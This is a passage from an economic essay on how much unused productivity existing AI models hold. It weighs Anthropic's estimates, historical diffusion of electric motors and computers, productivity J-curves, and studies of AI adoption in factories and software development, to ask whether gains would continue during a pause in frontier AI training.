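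The 80 per cent figure is doubtful. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a description. But the test did not measure how much time AI saves. Transcripts also leave out any work after the user leaves the chat, and the user may spend a long time checking and repairing the output.

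Failures and checking can use up much of the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of 80 per cent. If the AI fails one time in three and the worker must then do the task by hand, the average time rises to 32 minutes. If checking adds 10 minutes every time, the average rises to 42 minutes and the saving falls to 30 per cent. The failure rate is close to what Anthropic later reported for Claude, but the checking time is invented.

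In January 2026, Anthropic made a correction of this kind by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's success rate. On Claude.ai, the chatbot's website, the success rate was 70 per cent for tasks requiring less than a high-school education and 66 per cent for those requiring a college degree. Through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, the rate fell from around 60 per cent for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45 per cent for those of five hours or more. The correction is mild because it counts a failed attempt as no gain, even though the worker has lost time making the attempt and discovering that it failed.

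Anthropic also allowed for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as many hours in the classroom, so total output rises less than planning speed. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily production can shift from slow tasks to fast ones. The headline estimate assumes a value of 1. At 0.5, tasks depend heavily on one another, and the slow ones limit total output.

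| What the estimate allows for | Added labour productivity growth, points a year | Implied potential, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Failed tasks, Claude.ai | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Failed tasks, API | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks, Claude.ai | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks, API | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The two lowest estimates are the most credible, because models fail and most jobs contain work that AI cannot speed up. But economists disagree about the elasticity. If it were 1.5, workers could concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, and the gain before allowing for failures would be 2.2 to 2.6 points a year.

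Subtracting the 1.1 per cent realized in the worked case from the two lowest estimates leaves a backlog of 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of output. In the United States, that would be worth between $750 billion and a little over $1 trillion a year. This is a large sum, but it would equal roughly three or four years of ordinary growth in total factor productivity, which has tended to be a little under 1 per cent a year since the early 2000s.

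Part of the apparent backlog may come from a difference in measurement, because this subtraction uses Claude's estimates of time saved for potential value and workers' own reports for realized value. Replacing Claude's 80 per cent with the 26 per cent that workers report would cut the headline potential to about a fifth, or 2 per cent of output, not far above the 1.3 per cent that their reports imply they already realize. The 2 per cent figure is probably too low, since an assisted hour can include much work that AI did not touch. But a supporter of premise 1 has to use the same measure of savings for future use as for present use.

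The estimate could also be too low by just as much. The January sample held a million conversations, and Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. It chose this cutoff because it reproduced the 1.8 points of the earlier report, so the agreement between the two headline figures does not independently confirm the estimate. If Anthropic had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the result would have been about 5 points a year, or 30 per cent of output. Fifteen conversations in a million seem too few to conclude that AI could speed up a task wherever people perform it. However, a high cutoff excludes many tasks for which AI is useful but which few people bring to Claude.

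### Models released since

All these estimates describe models from 2025 or earlier. The January report used conversations from mid-November 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's software tests, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take people about five hours, compared with about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released stronger models, which must have raised the potential because they succeed more often and at more kinds of work. Estimates for 2026 models alone are hard to find.

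The nearest substitute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, addresses a different question. In this Anthropic working paper, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030, separating the tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for them, and the gain on each. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, which they describe as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

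Each of the three figures combines wider use of AI with improvements in the models between now and 2030, including models that a frontier training pause would prevent. The figures also reflect how much people actually use AI by that year, which falls short of full absorption, so none of them measures a backlog. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge work without it. The backlog could well be larger then than it is today, despite four more years of adoption, because better models would have added potential uses faster than people took them up.

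The modest scenario already looks low. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), it has people using AI for 4 per cent of tasks by 2030, whereas American workers reported in 2026 that AI already helped them in a larger share of their hours. Shares of tasks and hours are not directly comparable, since AI may play only a small part in an assisted hour. Even so, some economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

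### Gaps in exposure and in use

Two other measures compare what AI could do with what people use it for, without putting a value on the difference. In March 2026, Anthropic compared occupations' theoretical exposure to AI with their observed exposure. The theoretical scores come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, which gave a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model needed extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. By these scores, AI could help with 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. Observed exposure in the same occupations, which Anthropic calculated from work-related use of Claude, was 33 per cent.

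AI may be doing more than a third of what it could in these occupations, because the observed score counts only the use of Claude. A programmer who does everything with a rival product adds nothing to it. The score also gives half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person instead of doing the work automatically. If people in an occupation used Claude's help for every task but automated none, the occupation would score 50 per cent, and half of its theoretical exposure would look unused.

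Firms could not easily capture value from some of the remaining gap. Eloundou and her co-authors gave a full score to authorizing drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies, but Anthropic has never observed anyone using Claude for this task. A language model could speed it up, but legal limits, existing pharmacy software or the need for a person to verify each prescription may prevent that. The scores also don't measure how much a task is worth.

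However, the theoretical scores understate what current models can do, because they describe language models as of early 2023, and newer ones can speed up tasks that then scored zero. The gap is also much narrower in some jobs than in others. Computer programmers, who belong to the same broad group, have an observed exposure of 75 per cent, so some workers included in the averages may have little backlog left.

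The other gap, which OpenAI cited when it popularized the term "capability overhang", is between typical and heavy users. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) explains how the company calculated its factor of seven. OpenAI compared ChatGPT users at the 95th percentile with the median user, both on the $20-a-month Plus plan, by counting reasoning tokens, which a model generates before it answers. The heavy users consumed seven times as many in total and almost three times as many per message, which implies that they also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

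Reasoning tokens measure how much processing a model does, and more processing need not produce more value, as heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would both use those features more and save more time.

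Because of this self-selection, heavy users are a poor guide to how much everyone else could gain. With any product, users at the 95th percentile use it far more than the median user, even when everyone already uses it as much as they need. The heaviest users of spreadsheets are probably accountants, and we wouldn't expect a nurse who used them as often to gain as much.

Subscribers who have never tried a feature are better evidence of unused potential. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19 per cent had never used data analysis and 14 per cent had never used reasoning. Many of them may not know what these features could do for them. Some evidence also suggests that practice helps. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response.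 It attributes this to habits and strategies they have learned, but it may also be that people for whom Claude worked badly stopped using it, leaving a more successful group.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in a large estimate, and it used its own model to estimate how much time the model had saved. But Anthropic also published corrections that cut its headline figure by up to two-thirds, which makes the lower estimates more believable than the first one. OpenAI has published no comparable correction for self-selection. To find out what typical users could gain, it would have to pick some at random, teach them to work as heavy users do, and compare their output with that of the others.

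## How long earlier technologies took to be absorbed

A backlog worth 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of output could last two years or thirty, depending on how fast firms use it up. The best evidence on speed comes from older technologies, because economists can follow their diffusion (their spread across users and into the way people work) over many decades.

### Lags and S-shaped curves

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and someone starting to use it. If a tool goes on sale in 2020 and a firm starts using it in 2026, the firm's lag is six years. The lag for a whole economy depends on whether we measure it to the first user, the median user or the last.

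The share of firms using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people know the technology, then quickly as they learn from one another and prices fall, and slowly again when only reluctant firms remain. Suppose 1 per cent of firms use a technology in year 0, and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every two years. The share reaches 4 per cent in year 4, 14 per cent in year 8, 39 per cent in year 12, 72 per cent in year 16 and 91 per cent in year 20. The median firm adopts the technology after about 13 years. If adoption carried on regardless of a pause, another 25 per cent of firms would adopt the technology during a four-year pause starting in year 8, but only about 6 per cent would during one starting in year 20.

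This curve measures how many people use a technology, but not how much they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that the spread of technologies doesn't follow the standard S-shaped formula when the data include depth of use. One likely reason is that the share of users cannot exceed 100 per cent, but people who own a telephone can always make more calls. So even if the share of firms using AI stopped growing, those firms could continue to absorb it for a long time.

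### Forty-five years on average

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the source of the most quoted figure for how long adoption takes. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred these lags from the shape of each country's curve. In their model, a technology is a family of production methods, and improved versions keep appearing. The first versions a country adopts raise productivity a lot, and later ones raise it less. Use of the technology therefore grows steeply at first and then flattens, and the amount of bend indicates how long ago the country started using it. The estimates depend on assumptions about how demand for the technology grows with the economy. In the 2008 version of the study, they had enough data for 1,278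 technology-country pairs and obtained precise and plausible lags for two-thirds of them. The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, and differences between technologies explained three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

The 45-year average is a poor guide to AI. It covers many poor countries and some very old technologies, and adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years. More importantly, the average measures how long a country took to begin using a technology, not how long its firms then took to get the full benefit.

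Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate how late a technology arrived in a country from how much people there used it. Their method starts from a pattern in data on telephone calls, which *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The countries' curves have roughly the same shape but are shifted sideways and up or down. A sideways shift means that the telephone arrived later, and a downward shift means that people used it less for the size of their economy. An earlier version of the study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, estimates both shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

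Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in when new technologies arrive but widened in how intensively they are used. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper that adds newer digital and energy technologies, also finds that adoption lags have fallen, and that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

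This resembles the wide but shallow use of AI in the surveys, and it supports the claim that depth can lag far behind access. But some of these gaps in intensity have lasted for generations, which is a problem for the argument about a pause, because a gap that never closes provides no growth during the pause. However, the comparison is between whole countries, and firms within one rich country have more similar schools, courts and banks.

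### The electric motor

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made factory electrification the standard example of slow absorption. David used the electric motor as a precedent to explain why rapid innovation in computing had come with disappointing productivity growth.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with output per hour rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

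| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Electricity took over about half of factory power in the first twenty years, while output per hour rose by 28 per cent. It took over only another quarter in the next ten years, but output per hour rose by 72 per cent. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that manufacturing's total factor productivity growth jumped at the same point, from 0.2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3 per cent a year in the following decade. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few successful industries cannot explain the increase.

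Devine attributes the delay to the way factories distributed power. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This could save fuel, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was small. In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers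 could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Unit drive nevertheless became the usual system only in the 1920s. Few owners wanted to scrap factories that still worked, and unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909, manufacturers generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought power from utilities for 57 per cent of it.

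Records of individual factories confirm part of this account. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to switch, and so were corporations compared with partnerships or individual owners, probably because corporations could raise money more easily. Lack of money and power lines therefore slowed electrification, as did the difficulty of redesigning factories.

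Electricity was only one cause of the 1920s surge in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright stress the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave factory owners a reason to reorganize. Damron cites studies that attribute between a quarter and half of the productivity growth in 1920s manufacturing to electrification.

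### When the clock starts

The length of the lag depends on when we count the technology as available. Counting from 1883, factories took more than forty years to absorb electric power. But David and Wright think electrification gained momentum only between 1914 and 1917, when the prices utilities charged fell substantially in real terms. Counting from then, most of the transition took little more than a decade, and the earlier delay looks more like a wait for the technology to become good and cheap enough.

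The motor itself had improved greatly. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor, which Westinghouse began selling in 1892, was smaller, cheaper and simpler than earlier motors, and it did not give off sparks. Steam turbines later made large power stations much more economical. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls a technology's diffusion and its improvement "mutually interdependent", so a technology may still be unfinished during a long period of slow adoption.

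A halt to motor development in 1885 would have prevented much of what factories achieved in the 1920s, but a halt in 1895 would probably have prevented much less, because the alternating-current motor was already on sale. Most factories still lacked cheap power, suitable machine tools and new buildings. A pause in frontier training would allow their AI counterparts, such as cheaper inference, better harnesses and reorganized work. The history of electrification therefore supports the argument for a pause if today's models are like the motors of 1895, but not if they are like those of 1885.

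David and Wright also suggest that the First World War delayed investment in unit drive, so American factories had to catch up in the 1920s. If so, they caught up quickly. But we can infer little from this about how fast developers could make up for a pause, because the war delayed the use of an existing technique, while a pause would delay the making of new models.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

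In the summer of 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David, American output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points slower than between 1950 and 1972. Growth then picked up for roughly a decade, which economists usually date from about 1995.

David thought that offices had used personal computers much as early factories used motors. Companies began with the uses that required the least reorganization. Much of the time, staff used many of the new machines as simple display terminals for the company's mainframe. They produced better-looking reports and presentations, but the structure of the work hardly changed. Reorganization also costs money before it brings returns, so measured productivity can stall at first, which economists call the productivity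 J-curve.

Daniel Sichel, another economist, argued more simply that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to have much effect. David's own figures give this some support. Computers provided only 0.56 per cent of the services that businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. On this view, Solow was looking for large gains too early. David accepted that the point might be valid but did not think it explained why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

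One of David's observations favours a pause. He thought that constant software changes took up a lot of less skilled users' time and kept companies from settling into efficient routines. If firms have the same trouble with AI, a year or two without new frontier models could help some of them absorb the existing ones.

The improvement after 1995 is weaker evidence for the argument, because the computers of 1995 were far better than those of 1987 and companies were beginning to use the World Wide Web, which did not exist when Solow made his remark. Rapid progress in making chips and computers also directly raised productivity. With only the machines of 1987, companies could have continued to reorganize, but without that gain or anything that depended on the Web. Even in January 2000, David reported that most optimistic economists were waiting to see whether the improvement would last.

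### Growing out of a backlog

Neither history is an example of an economy growing for long using only technology that already existed. Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War is a closer example. The economist Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that countries far behind the leading economy can grow faster than it by adopting methods it already uses. Western European productivity was well below the American level in 1950, and the gap narrowed greatly over the next 25 years.

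Abramovitz thought a country that was behind could catch up only if it also had what he called "social capability", by which he meant an educated population, technical competence, and companies, banks and governments able to organize large-scale production. Many poorer countries had more to gain from American methods than Europe did but failed to catch up. By analogy, a large backlog of unused AI capability doesn't guarantee rapid absorption. The firms with the most unused potential may also have the least reliable data and the fewest people able to redesign the work.

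American technology kept advancing throughout Europe's recovery, so Europeans had more to learn as they caught up. They also invested heavily, moved workers out of farming and opened their markets to trade. Even so, if American technology had stood still from 1950, Europe could probably have grown quickly for some years, because it had so much left to adopt. The United States would have lost more and sooner, since it had no comparable country to copy. Most companies today are like postwar Europe in how much existing AI they have left to adopt, except for the few that already use it very heavily, which are closer to the United States.

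Alexander Field, an economic historian, argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States, despite the Depression. He attributes this partly to businesses still exploiting earlier innovations, such as motor vehicles and the electrified factory. If he is right, productivity can grow quickly from existing technology even when businesses invest little.

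But American research did not pause in the 1930s. Field gives much of the credit for the decade's productivity growth to road building and to industrial laboratories, which expanded during those years. David and Wright's figures also suggest that the gains from redesigned factories were slowing, since growth in manufacturing total factor productivity fell to just under 2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1937. Field's claim depends more on transport, utilities and distribution, and he measures growth to 1941, when the economy had largely recovered. The decade shows that old innovations can keep producing gains after investment collapses, but not how large those gains would have been without new innovations.

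### How far the comparison holds for AI

Most of the physical obstacles to electrification are much smaller for AI. A firm can start using a model through its existing internet connection and computers, without buying a motor or waiting for a power line. Suppliers have to build data centres, but each customer pays only for what it uses. Lack of capital should therefore delay fewer firms than it did in North Carolina. Old investments such as outdated databases, software and contracts still matter, but a company can replace many of these without waiting for a building to wear out.

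Reorganizing work around AI may take as long as it did with earlier technologies. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft a report that three managers must still approve in turn is using AI much as the Taftville mill used its motor. David wrote that such transitions require new skills, forms of organization and legal rules, and typically take decades. But the technologies he studied also needed new machines and buildings, and factory owners often changed the building and the organization together, so these histories don't show how long reorganizing alone would have taken. Worker surveys provide some evidence that reorganizing around AI is slow, since the share of working time in which regular users get help from AI barely rose between 2024 and 2026.

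Firms that start late may need less time than the pioneers. David and Wright found that British industry, which began electrifying later than American industry, had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. Japan's transition was more complete than America's by 1930, even though Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology. Latecomers could copy designs that worked and avoid the leaders' mistakes. Firms could do the same with AI by buying software with a model built in or by hiring people who have reorganized similar work elsewhere. Faster adoption would use up the backlog of existing AI that firms have yet to adopt sooner.

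These histories may also make slowly adopted technologies seem more likely to succeed than they are. Historians study electricity and computers because both eventually transformed the economy, and a technology that firms tried for twenty years and then abandoned would rarely become a standard example. David warned that some of the effort in such transitions goes into approaches that fail.

If reorganizing work around AI takes as little as a decade, most firms will still be doing it at the end of a two-year pause. Existing models would therefore probably keep producing new gains throughout the pause, though better models might have sped up the reorganization. Unlike electric motors, which could not rearrange the machines around them, AI agents can already write some of the software that connects them to a company's systems. More capable agents might do most of that work, and a pause would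 delay them.

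## Complementary investment and organizational change

Connecting a model to a company's systems is only part of the work needed to use it. An insurer can buy access to a capable model in an afternoon. If it wants the model to settle small claims, it must first decide which policy records the model may read or change. Experienced claims handlers have to write down rules they have kept in their heads, and learn to spot a plausible wrong answer. Lawyers have to establish who pays if the model rejects a valid claim. A manager must choose which cases a person will check, and find other work for the handlers whose time the model frees.

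Economists use the term complementary investment for the spending on data, software, training and reorganizing work without which a new technology yields little. Much of this spending is staff time, so it rarely appears on an invoice for AI.

Microsoft gives a similar list of what companies need before they can use AI widely: a way to identify who is asking, permissions, connections to the company's data, and a record of what AI agents did and why. Companies also have to write instructions for how they do each piece of work, or an agent will start every task without knowing them. Microsoft sells much of this, so it has an interest in finding that customers need it. But some of its own product teams also stopped delivering features for three weeks, about 6 per cent of a working year, to work out how to use AI.

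In Gordon's *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), the investor Ming Lu cites McKinsey's finding that only 21 per cent of organizations using AI have redesigned workflows from end to end. The 6 per cent whose use of AI had the largest effect on profits were three times as likely to have done so. Redesign may have caused their success, but well-run companies are probably better at both redesigning work and making money.

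Money and staff time can't remove every obstacle to adoption. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that banks worry they will have to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Retraining a bank's staff would not settle how courts will divide the blame. Clearer law, insurance, or agents that make fewer unwanted purchases would help.

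### Inventions that users have to make

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described what they called general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains their three features: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. Users have to make many of those inventions themselves. The maker of an electric motor could not design each customer's factory, and the developer of a language model doesn't know how each insurer should handle claims.

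Better AI models and better ways of organizing work make each other more valuable. A better model increases an insurer's return on redesigning its claims department, which then has more use for better models. Neither the insurer nor the model's developer receives the full benefit of its work, because rivals may copy the insurer's redesign and the developer receives only a fee for use. Both therefore tend to invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole.

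During a pause in frontier training, users could keep investing in existing AI and redesigning their work around it. The argument for a pause depends on this being very valuable even if the models don't improve. It may well be for some years, but each successful redesign leaves fewer worthwhile ones to make. Without a pause, new models would keep making more redesigns worthwhile.

### Why measured output can fall first

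In a productivity J-curve, measured productivity falls or stalls before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute the pattern partly to how statisticians measure the economy. National accounts record an investment when a company buys a machine. If its employees then spend a month working out a better way to use it, the accounts usually record their wages but not the new method, although the company will benefit from the method for years.

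Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning the work, so measured output falls to 95. Those five are producing a new way of working, and if we value it at the five units the firm gave up, total output is still 100. The following year the five go back to their old jobs, and the same 100 employees produce 110 units.

| Year | Measured output | Unrecorded redesign work | Total output | Measured growth | Growth in total output |
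|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| Redesign | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5% | 0% |
| After | 110 | 0 | 110 | +15.8% | +10% |

The statistics understate productivity growth in the second year and overstate it in the third. Even the 10 per cent rise isn't all growth in total factor productivity, since part of it is a return on the five units of investment, like the return on a new machine.

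Measured output equals total output minus unrecorded investment. Measured growth is therefore too low while unrecorded investment takes a growing share of output, and too high while that share shrinks. If the firm kept five people on redesign permanently, its measured output would be about 5 per cent too low every year, but its measured growth would be correct. A J-curve can therefore explain a temporary slowdown in measured growth, but a steady rate of investment cannot explain a permanent one.

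The firm in the example gives up 5 units once and gains 10 a year as long as the new method remains useful. If a new model makes the method obsolete after one year, the firm gains only 5 overall. Microsoft acknowledges that the pace of AI development has made any blueprint provisional. A pause could make each redesign last longer and so make it a better investment, unless firms expected the pause to end soon.

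Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software. After adjusting for unrecorded investment connected with both, they found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed. The estimate depends on a model because the accounts do not contain that investment. Still, it makes it plausible that companies spend heavily on reorganizing around computers without the spending appearing as output.

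The 15.9 per cent is output that companies had already produced but statisticians had missed, so it is not an estimate of the backlog, which is value that users have yet to obtain. If AI's missing effect on productivity were entirely a measurement problem, the economy would be doing better than it looks, but that alone wouldn't show how much more it could gain from existing models.

### Losses in American factories

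In the invented firm, the fall in output is harmless because the redesign is worth what it cost. McElheran and colleagues found that AI caused real losses in American manufacturing. They worked with the Census Bureau to collect data for 2017 and 2021, when factories did not yet use large language models but used AI for tasks such as detecting defects, scheduling maintenance and forecasting sales.

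Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the index of AI use, a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences. The study also used whether a shortage of AI skills had held the plant back as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. With this method, the estimated loss was about 44 per cent.

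That figure applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having the skills, and the economists do not consider it typical. It could also be wrong if skilled staff affect productivity in other ways, which seems quite likely. The smaller estimate is safer, but it may understate the harm if better-run plants were more likely to adopt.

The plants' records indicate that productivity fell as half-finished goods piled up and factories bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants suffered most. About half of their productivity loss came with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets and of the causes of problems. These plants seem to have disrupted a good system before learning to run the new one. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

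Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with a 0.8 per cent rise in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. Plants that did not use AI also seem to have gained when other plants in the same company used it, so a loss at one plant may be larger than the company's overall loss.

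These later gains provide some support for a J-curve, but less than the early losses do. The study lacks the exact year each business adopted AI, so it cannot show when the benefits overtook the costs. Counting only surviving firms also makes the recovery look better, because the firms that AI harmed most may have closed.

If language models follow the same path, a company that began reorganizing at the start of a two-year pause might still be losing output when it ended. The gains during the pause would come mainly from companies that had started earlier. More time would help the newcomers, except those whose adoption was a mistake, which would never recover the cost.

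Some factories may have had good reason not to adopt AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), which draws on a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants, found that 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021. Plants with recent digital systems, such as cloud computing, were more likely to use it than those that relied on older computers on site. That fits the account of complementary investment. But the study also points to cost and a lack of applicable uses, and plants with no use for AI have no backlog of existing tools to adopt.

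### Faster coding and slower review

Software companies have fewer machines to rearrange but face a similar problem when AI speeds up only one stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The company did not limit the use of AI tools.

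The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases since adoption of only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically firm. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

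Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then grew gradually to about twice its original level after nine months. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a result that could be due to chance. Old code may hold back AI somewhat as old buildings held back the electric motor, though the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages.

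The extra code soon overloaded its reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

The company coped mainly by using AI to review code as well. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Either the company had found a more efficient process or it had lowered its standards. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure would miss code that works today and becomes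 hard to maintain in three years.

The gain was also expensive. Average spending on one of the main tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Any estimate of the value of full absorption must subtract these costs. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with enthusiastic managers and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound.

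The slow build-up may have come from developers learning to get more from a model, as supporters of a pause might argue, or from the three new frontier models released during the study. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. It is therefore unclear whether the developers' gains would have continued or stopped early with only the models of June 2025.

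### From code to software that people use

Much work remains between a pull request and a useful product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone on an assigned task.

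The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all these tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version the developer makes available to users.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

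Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Developers were not assigned AI at random, and some may have adopted it just as they got busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and their estimate for the earliest AI tool could be compared with a field experiment. The exact effects remain uncertain, but the gap between the rise in commits and the rise in releases is too large to dismiss easily.

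Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks at the stages that people still perform. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for the time people spend reviewing it. Anthropic used a higher value, 0.5, to account for bottlenecks.

In a simplified calculation of how strong the limit is, the amounts of code (A) and human review (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³) raised to the power −⅓.

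- If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent.
- If A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent.
- If A grows without limit, output rises by 26 per cent.
- If A rises to 2.8 and H to 1.5, output rises by 80 per cent.

The equal weights are invented, and real software passes through more than two stages. But once AI has made coding much faster, a model that only writes more code adds almost nothing, while better review adds a great deal. This is probably the strongest argument for expecting existing models to produce large gains during a pause. The argument is weaker if the next model also reviews code well or makes fewer mistakes for people to find, because that model would itself relieve the review bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues mention this possibility.

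They also used data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge to examine whether people used the additional software. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in the first three months after launch, measured by downloads or number of ratings, did not rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest number of users.

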